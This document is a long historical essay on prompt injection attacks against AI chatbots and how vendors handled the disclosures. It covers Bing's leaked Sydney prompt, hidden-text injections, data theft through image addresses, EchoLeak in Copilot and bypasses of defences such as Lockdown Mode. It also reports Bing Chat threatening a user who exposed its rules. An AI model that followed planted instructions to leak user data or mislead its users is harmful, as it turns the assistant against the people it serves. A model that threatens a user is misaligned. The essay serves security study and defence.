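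The private report did not lead to a visible fix either. GPT-3 failed Goodside's simplest example about 130 days after OpenAI acknowledged Preamble's email. OpenAI may have been working on the problem internally, and a new kind of flaw could easily take longer than that to fix. In early March 2023, ten months after the report, OpenAI introduced ChatML, a format that labels each piece of text with its source (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). OpenAI hoped the labels would help it reduce prompt injections and eventually solve the problem. The labels are somewhat similar to Preamble's trusted and untrusted tokens, but no public evidence connects the two.

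Two months later, OpenAI's training materials recommended putting delimiters, or special characters, before and after the user's text. Willison wrote in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023) that this was the first solution he knew of that OpenAI itself had published, and that it didn't work. He evidently didn't count ChatML. Public attention hadn't led to a fix either, but developers now had a name for the problem and had quickly learned which defenses failed.

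The argument for Preamble's silence is that the attack was easy to copy and OpenAI couldn't block it. Users hijacked the remoteli.io bot within days of Goodside's post, which supports this argument. But the episode also shows that public warnings don't always work, because the bot's makers either missed the news or went ahead anyway.

Still, the silence probably protected very few people. McHugh concedes that prompt injection "did not pose a critical threat to AI customers" in 2022, when the models had no access to company databases or outside networks. That is a milder judgment than the preprint's "major security vulnerability", and it weakens the argument for secrecy. The serious dangers came later, when developers connected models to web pages, email and private files, which made indirect prompt injection and data theft possible. An earlier public warning would have given developers more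 time to think about those designs. Under the customary 90-day deadline, Preamble would have published on August 1, about six weeks before Goodside.

Secrecy also depends on nobody else having the same idea, and somebody else soon did. On May 13, ten days after Preamble's email, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether an attacker could do the equivalent of SQL injection to services built on GPT-3 and make them repeat their original instructions. The tweet used the words "prompt injection" but didn't demonstrate an attack. Few people seem to have noticed it, though anyone who read it could have tried the idea right away.

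### Who found it

Goodside and Willison got most of the early credit, but Preamble then began to claim credit too. A Hacker News user called upwardbound, who identifies as a Preamble researcher, pointed Willison to the preprint, and Willison added a link to it in his post. After the security writer Bruce Schneier blogged about the attack (Schneier (2022), in *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems*), Preamble's Jon Cefalu left a comment on September 23 saying that he had discovered it on May 3. He said he was releasing the report because of the news coverage and because people were now using the attack in the wild. In October Schneier added a link to details from "the researcher who discovered the problem".

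Preamble has a commercial interest in this account. In the October 2024 press release announcing its patent, Preamble (2024) claimed exclusive rights to its method of mitigating prompt injection and advertised its security platform. But the provisional patent application of May 4, 2022, also supports the early date, because it is hard to explain unless Preamble already knew about the flaw. No one has produced an earlier documented report, though others could have noticed the flaw before then without writing it down, since all it took was typing a contrary instruction into GPT-3.

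Preamble called the flaw "command injection". McHugh credits Willison with the term that replaced it, "prompt injection", but Willison has since written that @himbodhisattva coined it "four months before I did".

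## Bing Chat (2023): leaked instructions and commands hidden in web pages

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, about five months after prompt injection got its name. The chatbot ran on OpenAI technology and could search the web before answering, which ChatGPT couldn't do at the time. On February 8, Stanford University student Kevin Liu got it to print its system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), he needed only a plainly worded request, much like the ones that had worked on GPT-3.

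Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023) reproduces the February 9 tweet in which Liu published the prompt. The prompt gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and instructed it not to disclose that name. Other rules covered its tone, copyrighted text and jokes that could hurt a group of people. Willison (2023) quotes a line instructing Sydney to refuse to share the rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

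Liu's tweet proved little by itself, because a language model can invent a plausible list of rules. But on the same day Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, used a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer, and got the same list. Two invented lists would be very unlikely to match. Von Hagen also posted a screenshot on Twitter, and the press coverage doesn't mention either student contacting Microsoft first.

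By Friday, Liu's original request had stopped working. He guessed that Microsoft had only adjusted a content filter, so he tried another method and got the prompt again. If he was right, Microsoft reacted to a public post within about two days, far faster than OpenAI visibly reacted to Preamble's private email. But the change would have blocked only one wording and left the weakness in place.

On February 14, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine. She called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls". In a statement that BGR also quotes, she said Sydney was the internal codename of an earlier chat project.

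That same day, von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that the chatbot correctly listed some public details about him, then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and objected to his attempts to expose its secrets. In a tweet reproduced by the technology newsletter Stratechery, von Hagen also quoted it as saying, "My rules are more important than not harming you". He told TIME that he didn't feel in danger because the chatbot could do so little.

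Other users found such replies hard to reproduce, which would also have made a report about a threatening reply hard to triage. Ben Thompson of Stratechery tried the prompts from several widely shared Bing conversations and failed to get the same results. He suspected that the chatbot was learning or that Microsoft was updating it. He finally got a similar reply by following up on von Hagen's tweet.

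### Is a system prompt a secret?

Microsoft evidently wanted to keep the prompt private, but people who work on AI security disagree about whether a leak like this is a vulnerability.

The leak could be considered a vulnerability because an outsider got something the developer meant to hide. A competitor could copy the wording, which is why Willison had expected some startups to guard their prompts closely. Reading how the developer phrased a rule may also make it easier to get around. Bing's own instructions included a statement that the rules were confidential, and if that counts as a security policy, the leak fits CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability.

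Anthropic takes the opposite position. In a 2026 post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, it says that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks". It excludes them from its scheme for rating jailbreaks, doesn't intend to prevent them, and publishes its own system prompts.

This is easy for Anthropic to say about its own prompts, since it already publishes them. A business that builds a product on another company's model may feel differently about instructions it spent months refining, but it can't count on the model to keep them secret. The model has to read the system prompt to follow it, and it may fail to obey an instruction not to repeat the text. A vendor that accepts prompt leaks as vulnerabilities is therefore promising to fix them, when it can probably only make prompts harder to extract.

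How serious a prompt leak is depends largely on what the prompt contains. The Sydney rules were mostly about manners, and their release exposed no customer's data. If a developer had put a password in the prompt, the leak would have been a serious breach, though the mistake to correct would be putting the password there. Publication can also benefit users. One of Sydney's rules barred it from writing jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians or activists, and people who rely on a search engine have some reason to want to know about such restrictions.

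The Sydney leak counts as a flaw under the wider definition, because the chatbot broke a stated policy. It counts as a vulnerability only if someone suffered real harm from it, and there is little evidence that it did more than cause Microsoft some embarrassment.

### Text from a third person

Liu and von Hagen had attacked chatbots that they were using themselves. Before replying to von Hagen on February 14, however, Bing had apparently searched the web and found public posts about the leak, which changed how it treated him.

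*More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), later renamed "Not what you've signed up for", mentions what seems to be this case. It describes a user who had written a critical post about Bing Chat and met with hostility when it looked him up, and calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection. The label doesn't quite fit, because nobody had written an instruction to be hostile, and Bing also threatened other people, including the philosophy professor Seth Lazar. Microsoft blamed long chat sessions of 15 or more questions for much of the strange behavior. But the case led naturally to the paper's subject, what someone could do by planting text on purpose.

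The answer depends on who controls which text. Microsoft wrote Bing's system prompt, and the user typed the questions. When the chatbot looked something up, its input also included a web page that someone else had written. That person is in the same position as the job applicant who hid a line in a CV.

The victim is therefore the user, who sees an answer from a trusted product but not the hidden text that shaped it. The chatbot acts with the user's access, so an attacker can make an assistant with mailbox access read the user's mail. Greshake and colleagues distinguish between passive injections, which sit on a website or in a code repository until a model retrieves them, and active ones, which an attacker sends to a chosen target, for example by email.

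### What the tests showed

The researchers had no access to Bing Chat, so they first built their own target, a chat app running on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. It had tools for searching, opening web pages, sending email and reading an address book. The tools returned material the researchers had prepared and did not connect to real systems.

In one test, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born, and the app retrieved a mock Wikipedia page with an instruction hidden in a comment invisible to ordinary readers. The instruction took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input, or 1.8%. It directed the model to a second, longer set of instructions, and the model then gave Einstein's birth date in a pirate accent. The accent was a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want. The test showed that a short command could work even in a long page.

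In another test, closer to a computer worm, an email contained instructions for the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the user's address book, and the assistant sent it to three fictional contacts. In a further test, the app saved part of an injection in its long-term memory, and the attacker regained control after the researchers reset the conversation.

Some attacks worked poorly. When the planted text told the model to persuade the user to reveal their real name, it often didn't ask, or didn't pass the name on, until the researchers made it repeat the command in its own replies. Injections aimed at a tool that suggests code were much less effective in larger programs. In the February version of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't check whether products in use were vulnerable.

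Greshake and his colleagues got access to Bing Chat soon after releasing their paper. A version of the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser could, with the user's permission, read the page open in the browser. Greshake published a demonstration in which a web page contained instructions to Bing in a font of size zero. If the user chatted with Bing while the page was open, Bing tried to find out their name and send it to the attacker, even if the user hadn't asked about the page or clicked on anything in it.

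In another example, the chatbot told the user that it was placing an order for them and needed their credit card details, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Greshake told Vice that an attacker wouldn't need to own the website, because they could put the commands in a comment on someone else's page.

The expanded version of May 2023 added attacks that distort information instead of stealing it. The researchers made Bing deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize and refuse to use The New York Times as a source. In one session, Bing defended the refusal by citing an article about the newspaper losing its "verified" badge on Twitter as evidence that the newspaper had lost its credibility. A user would have trouble catching this because Bing drew its false conclusion from a real article.

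The paper gives no success rates for Bing, though Greshake and colleagues say their prompts often worked as first written. They tested with local files and the sidebar, and avoided planting prompts where Bing's search engine could find them and serve them to strangers. This was responsible, but it left open how reliably a planted page would reach a victim through an ordinary search. Some evidence from outside the team suggests that public pages worked too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* describes "Bring Sydney Back", a website Cristiano Giardina built that used indirect injection to revive the Sydney persona in Edge. The mechanism was the same, though his visitors presumably wanted to meet Sydney and so weren't victims.

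### Two weeks from idea to publication

Koltermann (2023) reports in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered* that in mid-February Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres, of the German IT company sequire technology, took the idea to researchers at CISPA, a security research center in Saarbrücken. Within a week they had run the first experiments and written them up. The demonstration on Bing was public by March 1, when Willison posted about it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

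The May version of the paper states that the researchers "responsibly disclosed" the vulnerabilities to OpenAI and Microsoft. It gives no dates and reports no replies, and the February version has no section on disclosure, so it isn't clear whether the companies heard before the public did. The researchers had no access to Bing until after the first version came out, so they could have given at most a few days' private warning about the sidebar before the demonstration went online. Compared with the 90-day deadline, this was close to full disclosure, and the team also published its test apps and, later, all its prompts for Bing.

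Greshake and colleagues justify this by arguing that a clear-cut defense was at least hard to achieve, that companies were rushing such products out, and that users needed to know the risk. The argument is fairly strong here because there was no patch to delay publication for. The preview also had far fewer users than Bing Chat would have later, so an early warning could still influence the design. But the researchers published working examples for a product that some people were already using, and a general description might have been enough to warn them.

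Microsoft told Vice that it was "taking appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. It also advised customers to be careful with sensitive information. OpenAI didn't respond to Vice. According to Greshake, Microsoft also stopped Bing from reading sites on GitHub Pages, the free service that hosted the demonstration. This disabled the published example, but an attacker could use any other host. In August, Koltermann reported that the vendors had not fully fixed the vulnerabilities.

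In the meantime, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reproduced some of the published attacks and then issued a formal warning on July 18. BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) calls the weakness intrinsic to current technology and states that there is no known reliable defense that doesn't significantly limit what the system can do. It advises companies to give a model as few powers as possible and to have a person approve critical actions. The warning also quotes OpenAI, which had acknowledged a proof of concept on June 13 and given developers similar advice.

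### A flaw with a victim

One of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reason doesn't apply when commands in a stranger's web page make the chatbot act against its user's interests. Microsoft (2025) describes the possible harm in ordinary security terms, as theft of the user's data or actions taken with the user's credentials.

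The standard severity questions also have clear answers here. The attacker works over the web, the victim has to open a page and chat, and the attack leaks personal data. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, when a researcher reported a way to steal data through Bing Chat on April 8, 2023, Microsoft's security team handled it like any other vulnerability and notified him of a fix on June 15. That took 68 days, well within the customary deadline.

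The sidebar attack relied partly on the user, who had to type in the name or card number, as in phishing, so Microsoft's advice to be careful was reasonable. But BSI points out that users usually can't detect the attack by inspecting the source, because the commands may be invisible or encoded. It adds that a manipulated chatbot might persuade the user to approve a harmful action, which weakens human approval as a safeguard.

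Greshake and colleagues call it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since everyone in the field already knew that prompts could redirect a model. They had found a new way to deliver the prompt. Under CVE's rules, indirect prompt injection as a category can't get an identifier, but a flaw in a particular product that lets a web page extract the user's data could qualify. A researcher can also report that flaw to the product's maker and expect a fix.

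Each fix has blocked only one route of attack. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier (2025) describes how a researcher named Bargury attacked ChatGPT by hiding 300 words of instructions in a shared document that looked like a company's meeting policy. The instructions were in white, size-one text, whereas Greshake had used size-zero text.

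## Stealing chat data through prompt injection (2023 to 2026)

Greshake's demonstration on Bing Chat could steal only what the chatbot persuaded the user to type. In April 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told Microsoft about an attack that used an image to send out text already in the chat, without having to persuade the user to type anything. Over the next three years he and others found versions of this flaw in products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and smaller companies.

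### How an image gives away a conversation

A chatbot writes its replies as plain text with formatting marks, which the app turns into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model only has to write its web address, and the user's browser then requests the picture automatically. The address can include extra text after the server's name, and the server's owner can read that text in a log.

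Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a medical problem and then asks it to summarize a web page. A stranger has left a comment on the page with instructions for the chatbot to show a picture from the stranger's server and put a summary of the conversation in the picture's address. If the chatbot follows these instructions, the browser sends the summary to the stranger when it tries to load the picture. In a test on Bing Chat, described on Embrace The Red, Rehberger planted instructions to wait a couple of exchanges before adding the picture, and his server still received a secret from elsewhere on the page.

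The attack works only if the model treats the comment as an instruction and the app loads pictures from unchecked servers. No vendor knows how to rule out the first problem, but the second is an ordinary web design choice that a vendor can change by a deadline.

### Five reports in 2023

Microsoft changed Bing Chat by mid-June. As far as Rehberger could tell, the main change was a content security policy, a list of servers from which the browser may load material. The new list allowed pictures from only four Bing addresses.

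Rehberger reported the same flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI on April 9, 2023, a day after his report to Microsoft. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found it independently in late March. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger writes that OpenAI called image loading a feature and planned no changes. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the triage decision as "won't fix". In September he sent OpenAI a draft on more advanced versions of the attack and received only an automated response, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

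Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude within two weeks by requiring the user to click before a picture loads, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Microsoft had a second case in its Azure AI Playground, a site where developers try out models. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* rates that flaw as only medium severity, because the site couldn't yet read outside pages and a user would have had to paste in the hostile text.

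Google's chatbot Bard had a content security policy when Rehberger tested it. But the policy allowed every address under google.com, where Google lets the public run small programs. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains how he used one of these programs to collect the stolen text.

| Product | Date of report | Vendor's response | Fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | April 8, 2023 | Acknowledged the problem | Pictures only from listed servers, June 15 | 68 days |
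| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | April 9, 2023 | "Won't fix" | Partial check of addresses, by December 21 | About 256 days |
| Claude (Anthropic) | July 12, 2023 | Validated it on July 18 | Pictures load only after a click, July 26 | 14 days |
| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | July 24, 2023 | Was developing a fix on September 1 | Altered formatting so that pictures don't load, September 13 | 51 days |
| Bard (Google) | September 19, 2023 | Confirmed the fix when he asked | Apparently a filter on addresses, by October 19 | At most 30 days |

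Each vendor controlled its own app, so the fixes were similarly difficult, and the gap between 14 and 256 days probably comes mostly from OpenAI's triage decision. That decision was easier to defend in April, when few ChatGPT users had plugins, the add-ons that let it read web pages. Without plugins, a victim usually had to paste in the attacker's text. But Rehberger had warned OpenAI that plugins would let an attacker carry out the attack remotely, and OpenAI kept to its decision as it added more plugins.

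OpenAI changed course in December 2023 and began checking each image address in ChatGPT's web app with a service called url_safe, rather than blocking images from outside servers. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "a bit weird". OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for approving an address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the service still approved some addresses on Rehberger's own server. In a quick test, he could send out 9 of the 36 letters and digits, one at a time. The iPhone app didn't have the check yet.

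### EchoLeak and the CVE catalog

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers questions using an employee's email, documents and chats, so it can leak much more than Bing Chat could. On January 17, 2024, Rehberger reported that it could hide data in a link with invisible characters. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On February 10 he sent a complete attack, in which a malicious email made Copilot find other emails and hide their contents in a link. Microsoft opened a case three days later. At Microsoft's request, he dropped a plan to present the attack in April, and he published on August 24, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. The invisible characters may well have looked harmless on their own, but an attacker could combine them with other weaknesses.

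The startup Aim Security found a longer chain of weaknesses in the same product in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attacker sent an employee an email that looked like a guide to many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put the most sensitive information it had into the address of a picture.

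Microsoft had several defenses, and all of them failed. A classifier, a program trained to detect planted instructions, missed the email because it was worded like a message to a person. The software that removed outside links missed some ways of writing them. The content security policy blocked unknown servers but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would forward requests to them. Among other measures, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend in *EchoLeak* that such systems limit access to data based on where each piece of text came from.

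Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click on anything or open the email. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said five months was unusually long, partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said the attack had affected no customers.

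Aim didn't publish until Microsoft had finished its fix, well past the customary 90 days. The delay protected Copilot's users, but Aim believed other companies' AI agents had the same design weakness, and those companies' customers got no warning in the meantime. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress how widespread they might be. Its argument is still plausible because many products had the image flaw.

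EchoLeak also has a CVE entry, CVE-2025-32711. A copy of the record at GCVE (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and seriously breach confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. The standard scoring questions therefore suit this kind of flaw fairly well, though people can disagree about the answers.

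The catalog's categories fit the flaw less well. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as command injection, the term Preamble had used in 2022. The main record now uses a broader category, for programs that fail to neutralize special characters before passing text to another component. That category fits the picture's address reasonably well but not the malicious email, which consisted of ordinary sentences with nothing to neutralize.

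For software that customers install, such as a photo viewer, a CVE entry helps them check whether they have the right update. The EchoLeak record lists no version numbers because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the flaw there. The record is mainly useful as public evidence that the flaw existed and that Microsoft considered it critical. Its one-sentence description doesn't explain the fix.

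Other entries followed, including one for a Copilot flaw that INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) also lists with a score of 9.3. Another entry covers a leak in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how planted text could make the assistant leak a developer's passwords through these lookups without asking for approval. The security company Check Point found a similar opening in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS lookups.

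### Deadlines and partial fixes in ChatGPT

On April 15, 2025, the security company Tenable reported that a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt, which ChatGPT would submit as soon as somebody clicked it. An attacker could use this to make ChatGPT read a malicious page. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) gives an unusually full timeline of the disclosure. OpenAI said on April 30 that every user had the fix, but Tenable found on May 6 that the problem persisted. Two days later, OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. Tenable then asked for news twice, in May and June, and the only reply was that OpenAI was still working on it.

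Tenable then announced that it would publish on July 14, 90 days after its report. OpenAI replied on July 11 that it had improved url_safe and added protection against automatic submission. The timing suggests that the deadline helped, although OpenAI may have been close to finishing anyway.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published that November, describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques, some of which bypassed sensible precautions. OpenAI had a separate model read web pages without access to the user's stored memories, so that a hostile page could not expose private data. But the main model then read that model's summary as part of the conversation and could follow instructions in it. The url_safe service also treated every bing.com address as safe, including links that redirected to other sites. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but several of its demonstrations still worked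 in GPT-5, then the newest model.

Rehberger had found a similar weakness in url_safe, which treated a Microsoft domain as safe even though anyone could rent storage there and read the access logs. He reported it in October 2024. In August 2025, after asking for an update several times over the previous month and getting none, he published a demonstration without the planted text, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations, so a successful attack could steal much more data than in 2023.

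Rehberger's post was the first in a month of daily reports, mostly about coding assistants. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first fifteen. He found that vendors had fixed some flaws, but "an alarming number", which he doesn't specify, remained open after the 90 or 120 days Rehberger had allowed. He thought fixing most of these would make the tools much less useful. For example, a programming assistant that can't contact outside servers can't download the software packages it needs.

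### Copilot and ChatGPT in 2026

Microsoft was also slow to fix Copilot. On October 16, 2025, Rehberger reported that Copilot's previews of web pages could leak data. The previews blocked ordinary pictures from outside servers but still contacted a server to load a font. Microsoft reproduced the problem in November, paid a bounty in December and finished the fix on March 5, 2026, 140 days after the report. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24299.

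The security company Varonis reported a set of Copilot flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft didn't fix them until mid-August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft scored them 8.8 and listed them as CVE-2026-24301. The attack began with a link that ran a prompt when the victim clicked it, much like the one Tenable had found in ChatGPT. If the victim had connected Copilot to services such as Gmail, the prompt could collect data from them too. A malicious web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would remain even if the victim changed their password. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

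Microsoft took 68 days to fix the Bing Chat vulnerability in 2023, but about eight months to fix the ones used in the later attacks. Those attacks combined several weaknesses across more products, so the longer delay doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft took them less seriously. Users still waited longer for a fix, while the assistant had access to more of their data.

In June 2026, OpenAI tried a more general defense called Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. Check Point found a way around it through page previews, the same kind of feature that had failed in Copilot. The preview ran in an isolated sandbox within the app, but a pop-up window could escape it. In the desktop app, an attacker could steal chats without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, according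 to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

In October, Parameter Labs disclosed another flaw in the same preview feature. An attacker could share a ChatGPT conversation and take over the account of anyone who opened it and clicked the preview. In September, Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (2026) had also reported on a flaw that put users' sessions at risk. The preview flaws were mistakes in ordinary web software, and programmers could correct them without retraining a model.

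### Fixing the model or closing the route

Most of the fixes that outsiders could identify changed what the app could send or load, not the model. Rehberger argues that the outgoing channel is the only part of the system where a vendor can realistically enforce a rule. He uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. An email assistant is useless without the first two, so a vendor has to restrict the third to break the combination. A list of approved servers that the browser enforces every time is more reliable than a model that only sometimes resists planted instructions.

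Closing one route leaves the others open. The list may also be too broad, as it was at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, because large companies run services on their own domains that strangers can use. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2025. Claude's code-running environment could contact only approved servers, but these included Anthropic's own, and planted text could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Rehberger reported this on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside its program's scope, then said on October 30 that closing it had been a mistake, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

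Rehberger had suggested letting Claude contact only the logged-in user's account. In January, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how the security company PromptArmor had used the same route against Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. PromptArmor published its demonstration because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, but also encouraged them to let it organize their desktops.

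A vendor may also have to fix the same flaw separately in each version of its app. Anthropic fixed the image flaw in Claude's web app in July 2023, but Willison (2024) quotes a researcher announcing the fix for the iPhone app only in December 2024.

Even if a vendor blocks all outgoing data, a prompt injection can still make the model give the user a false summary or a persuasive reason to approve something harmful. Vendors therefore also work on the model and its filters, especially where the harm doesn't depend on sending data out. After Rehberger showed that a document could plant false memories in Copilot, Microsoft reported a fix in December 2025, which he thinks consisted of further training and better filtering of incoming text. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that the company runs against its own systems to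 measure such defenses. These measures make attacks fail more often, but if one wording gets through, the attacker can still extract data through any open route.

Some fixes block the route by which malicious instructions reach the assistant. Examples are OpenAI's protection against automatic submission and Anthropic's response to a Claude attack that hid instructions in a link. When Oasis Security published *Claudy Day*, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions but was still working on the other weaknesses used in the attack. Such fixes work well against links, but they don't stop instructions placed in the web pages and emails that people want the assistant to read.

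### A leak or an invention

In all these cases the researcher had planted the secret or controlled the account, so could show that the stolen text was real. A user who unexpectedly receives what looks like a stranger's data can't easily prove it is real. In August 2026 Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug bounty, disclosed a report from Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher who says ChatGPT showed him another person's medical information during ordinary use.

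Most of the public account of this case comes from Uzonyi (2026), who writes in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* that reviewers first closed his report as not reproducible and treated a related one as a duplicate. After he sent a more urgent version, an internal review validated a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it, gave the report the highest priority and paid him $2,000. The title of his report mentions prompt injection, but he acknowledges that the case involved none.

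Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was another user's, but according to the same page, OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. The fix and the payment are good evidence of a real fault, but they don't prove that the medical record belonged to a real person.

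He argues that triage failed because a language model can generate a convincing patient record, so a real leak and a fake one may look identical. In his view, names, dates and diagnostic codes that fit together should prompt a check before anyone closes the report. Such details are weak evidence by themselves, since current models can easily generate consistent ones. But a vendor might need little effort to search its logs and uploaded files for the text, and a missed leak could do serious harm.

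Reproducing the output is a poor test of whether a chatbot has leaked private data, although it helped confirm Bing's leaked rules. A fault that briefly mixes up two users' data might never recur, and a reporter who tries to trigger it again risks exposing more private records. Even if the details are real, the vendor must still find out whether they came from another user's account or from the model's training data, because these would need different fixes.

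## OpenAI's bug bounty (2023) and the flaws vendors agree to accept

ChatGPT had shown people other users' data once before, three years before Uzonyi's case became public, and OpenAI could prove that earlier leak. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on March 20, 2023. It traced the leak to redis-py, a free code library that its servers used to fetch temporary copies of user information, and the language model was not involved.

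OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the bug. The servers shared a pool of connections to the temporary store. A server would send a request over one connection, collect the answer and return the connection to the pool. If the request was canceled after it was sent but before the server collected the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request over that connection, possibly for a different person, then received the leftover answer. Usually it was the wrong type of data and caused an error, but sometimes it was the right type and a user saw somebody else's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI accidentally introduced a change that made cancellations much more frequent.

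Some users saw the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI then discovered that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiration dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few subscribers' details had reached a stranger, because someone would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during that window. It sent the library's maintainers a patch, added a check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it, and searched its logs to find and notify the people affected.

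On March 24, Gal Nagli, chief executive of the security company Shockwave, announced that OpenAI had fixed a different bug within hours of his report. The bug let an attacker take over a user's account. To load pages faster, websites often use a caching server to store copies of files that are the same for every visitor, such as style sheets. Nagli found that an attacker could disguise a link to a user's login data as a link to a style sheet. If the user clicked it, the caching server saved a copy of the data, which the attacker could then collect. *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Security Vulnerability That Caused Extended Downtime* (2023) quotes Nagli's post but wrongly presents his bug as the cause of the March 20 outage.

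OpenAI configured the caching server not to save anything from that address. Another researcher, Ayoub Fathi, then got around the fix and found that the same trick worked on all of ChatGPT's APIs, exposing whole conversations (Arghire, *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*). Fathi helped OpenAI close the remaining holes. Neither man received a reward, because OpenAI didn't have a bug bounty.

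### The bounty and its exclusions

OpenAI announced its bug bounty on April 11, less than three weeks after Nagli's post. It offered from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", and hired Bugcrowd to handle the reports (OpenAI, 2023). Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, counted 14 accepted flaws and more than 500 sign-ups by the next day. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but a single payment of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50.

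The program covered logins, payments, the API and OpenAI's own plugins, so the account takeover would presumably have earned Nagli some money. It excluded almost everything the model itself might write. OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd's site ruled out jailbreaks such as DAN ("do anything now"), a popular family of prompts that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. They also ruled out getting the model to write malicious code, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Reporters could submit these problems through a separate form, without payment. The only general exception was for output that also had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a system in the program.

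OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the bounty because, it said, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted this explanation when the program launched.

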